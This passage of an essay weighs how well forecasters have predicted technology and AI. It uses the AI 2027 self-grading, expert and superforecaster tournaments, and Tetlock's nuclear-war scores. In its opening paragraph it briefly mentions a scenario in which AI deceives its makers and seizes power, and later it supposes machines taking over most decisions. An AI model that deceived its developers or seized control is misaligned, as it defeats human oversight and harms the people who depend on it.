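Forecasters have also had mixed success with AI over the past few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates, very roughly, that measurable progress in 2025 went at 65% of the speed in the scenario *AI 2027*, and that most of the less measurable predictions were on schedule. If progress continued at that pace, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. That is a small error for a forecast that many readers found absurd. But the forecasters graded themselves, and the first year was the easiest to predict. The scenario's most important claims, about AI that deceives its makers and seizes power, concern later years.

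Expert panels have tended to err in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, to which Tetlock belongs, held a tournament in 2022 for experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. The institute reported in 2025 that the superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters were further off than the AI experts. One surprise doesn't prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since events with an 8.6% chance do happen.

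A newer panel is also cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the same institute, reports an April and May 2026 survey in which the median forecaster saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The definition is demanding, because AI would have to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, another of the institute's 2026 reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

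These results concern what AI can do and when. They are hardly any evidence of whether forecasters can predict its effects on wages, law or government, because AI has not yet changed these enough to test most of the forecasts.

### Whether the record applies to a change without precedent

Karnofsky thinks the record of past forecasts does apply to AI, because the science-fiction writers Clarke and Asimov were also predicting things that nobody had seen. As far as he could tell, they put little effort into their predictions. Today's forecasts of AI draw on surveys, long reports and training in using probabilities. He argues that even if these forecasts turned out no better than Clarke's and Asimov's, they would still be good enough to take seriously.

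Luu examined some recent forecasts of the long-term future and concluded that they used much the same reasoning as the failed futurists, with probabilities and other good practices added. Giving a forecast a 70% chance does not improve it if it comes from extending a curve too far. This criticism applies directly to Hanson's claim that the economy will double every month, which rests partly on a curve with only two earlier jumps. It applies less to his argument about copied lawyers, because there he explains why each investor would pay for one more copy.

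But all these forecasts came due in a world where people made the decisions and institutions changed at human speed, so the old success rates might be meaningless if machines took over most decisions. Tetlock and colleagues show how one unprecedented event could reverse a ranking of forecasters. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while the generalists put it at 13%. No war came, so over the following 25 years the experts had the better score, 0.01 against 0.06. If a war had begun in the first ten years, the generalists would have had the better score, 0.73 against 0.85.

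In their hundred-year forecasts, the experts also put the chance of a nuclear war by 2097 at 40%, and the generalists put it at 42%. These estimates are so close that knowing which group had done better so far doesn't help anyone decide how likely such a war is. Similarly, a superforecaster's success with elections and oil prices is weak evidence that they can predict what happens once machines can copy themselves.

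Still, the record gives more reason for doubt than for confidence. If good writers were right about only a third of the effects of technology while laws, families and markets stayed much the same, forecasters are unlikely to do better when those change as well. Hanson estimated that his analysis would inform at least 30% of future situations if his assumptions held. That is consistent with the record, though it doesn't measure the same thing as the scores for Clarke or Asimov, and it is far more modest than Kahn and Wiener's 90 to 95%.

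Forecasters could also make their claims easier to check. An economist could now adapt Hanson's prediction about wages to AI. She could predict that five years after AI systems can reliably do a contract lawyer's job, firms will pay no more than four times the systems' running cost for that work. She would have to say which contracts count, what "reliably" means and how confident she is. If AI companies then charged forty times their running costs, she would be wrong, and other forecasters would have to ask what had kept competition from lowering the price.
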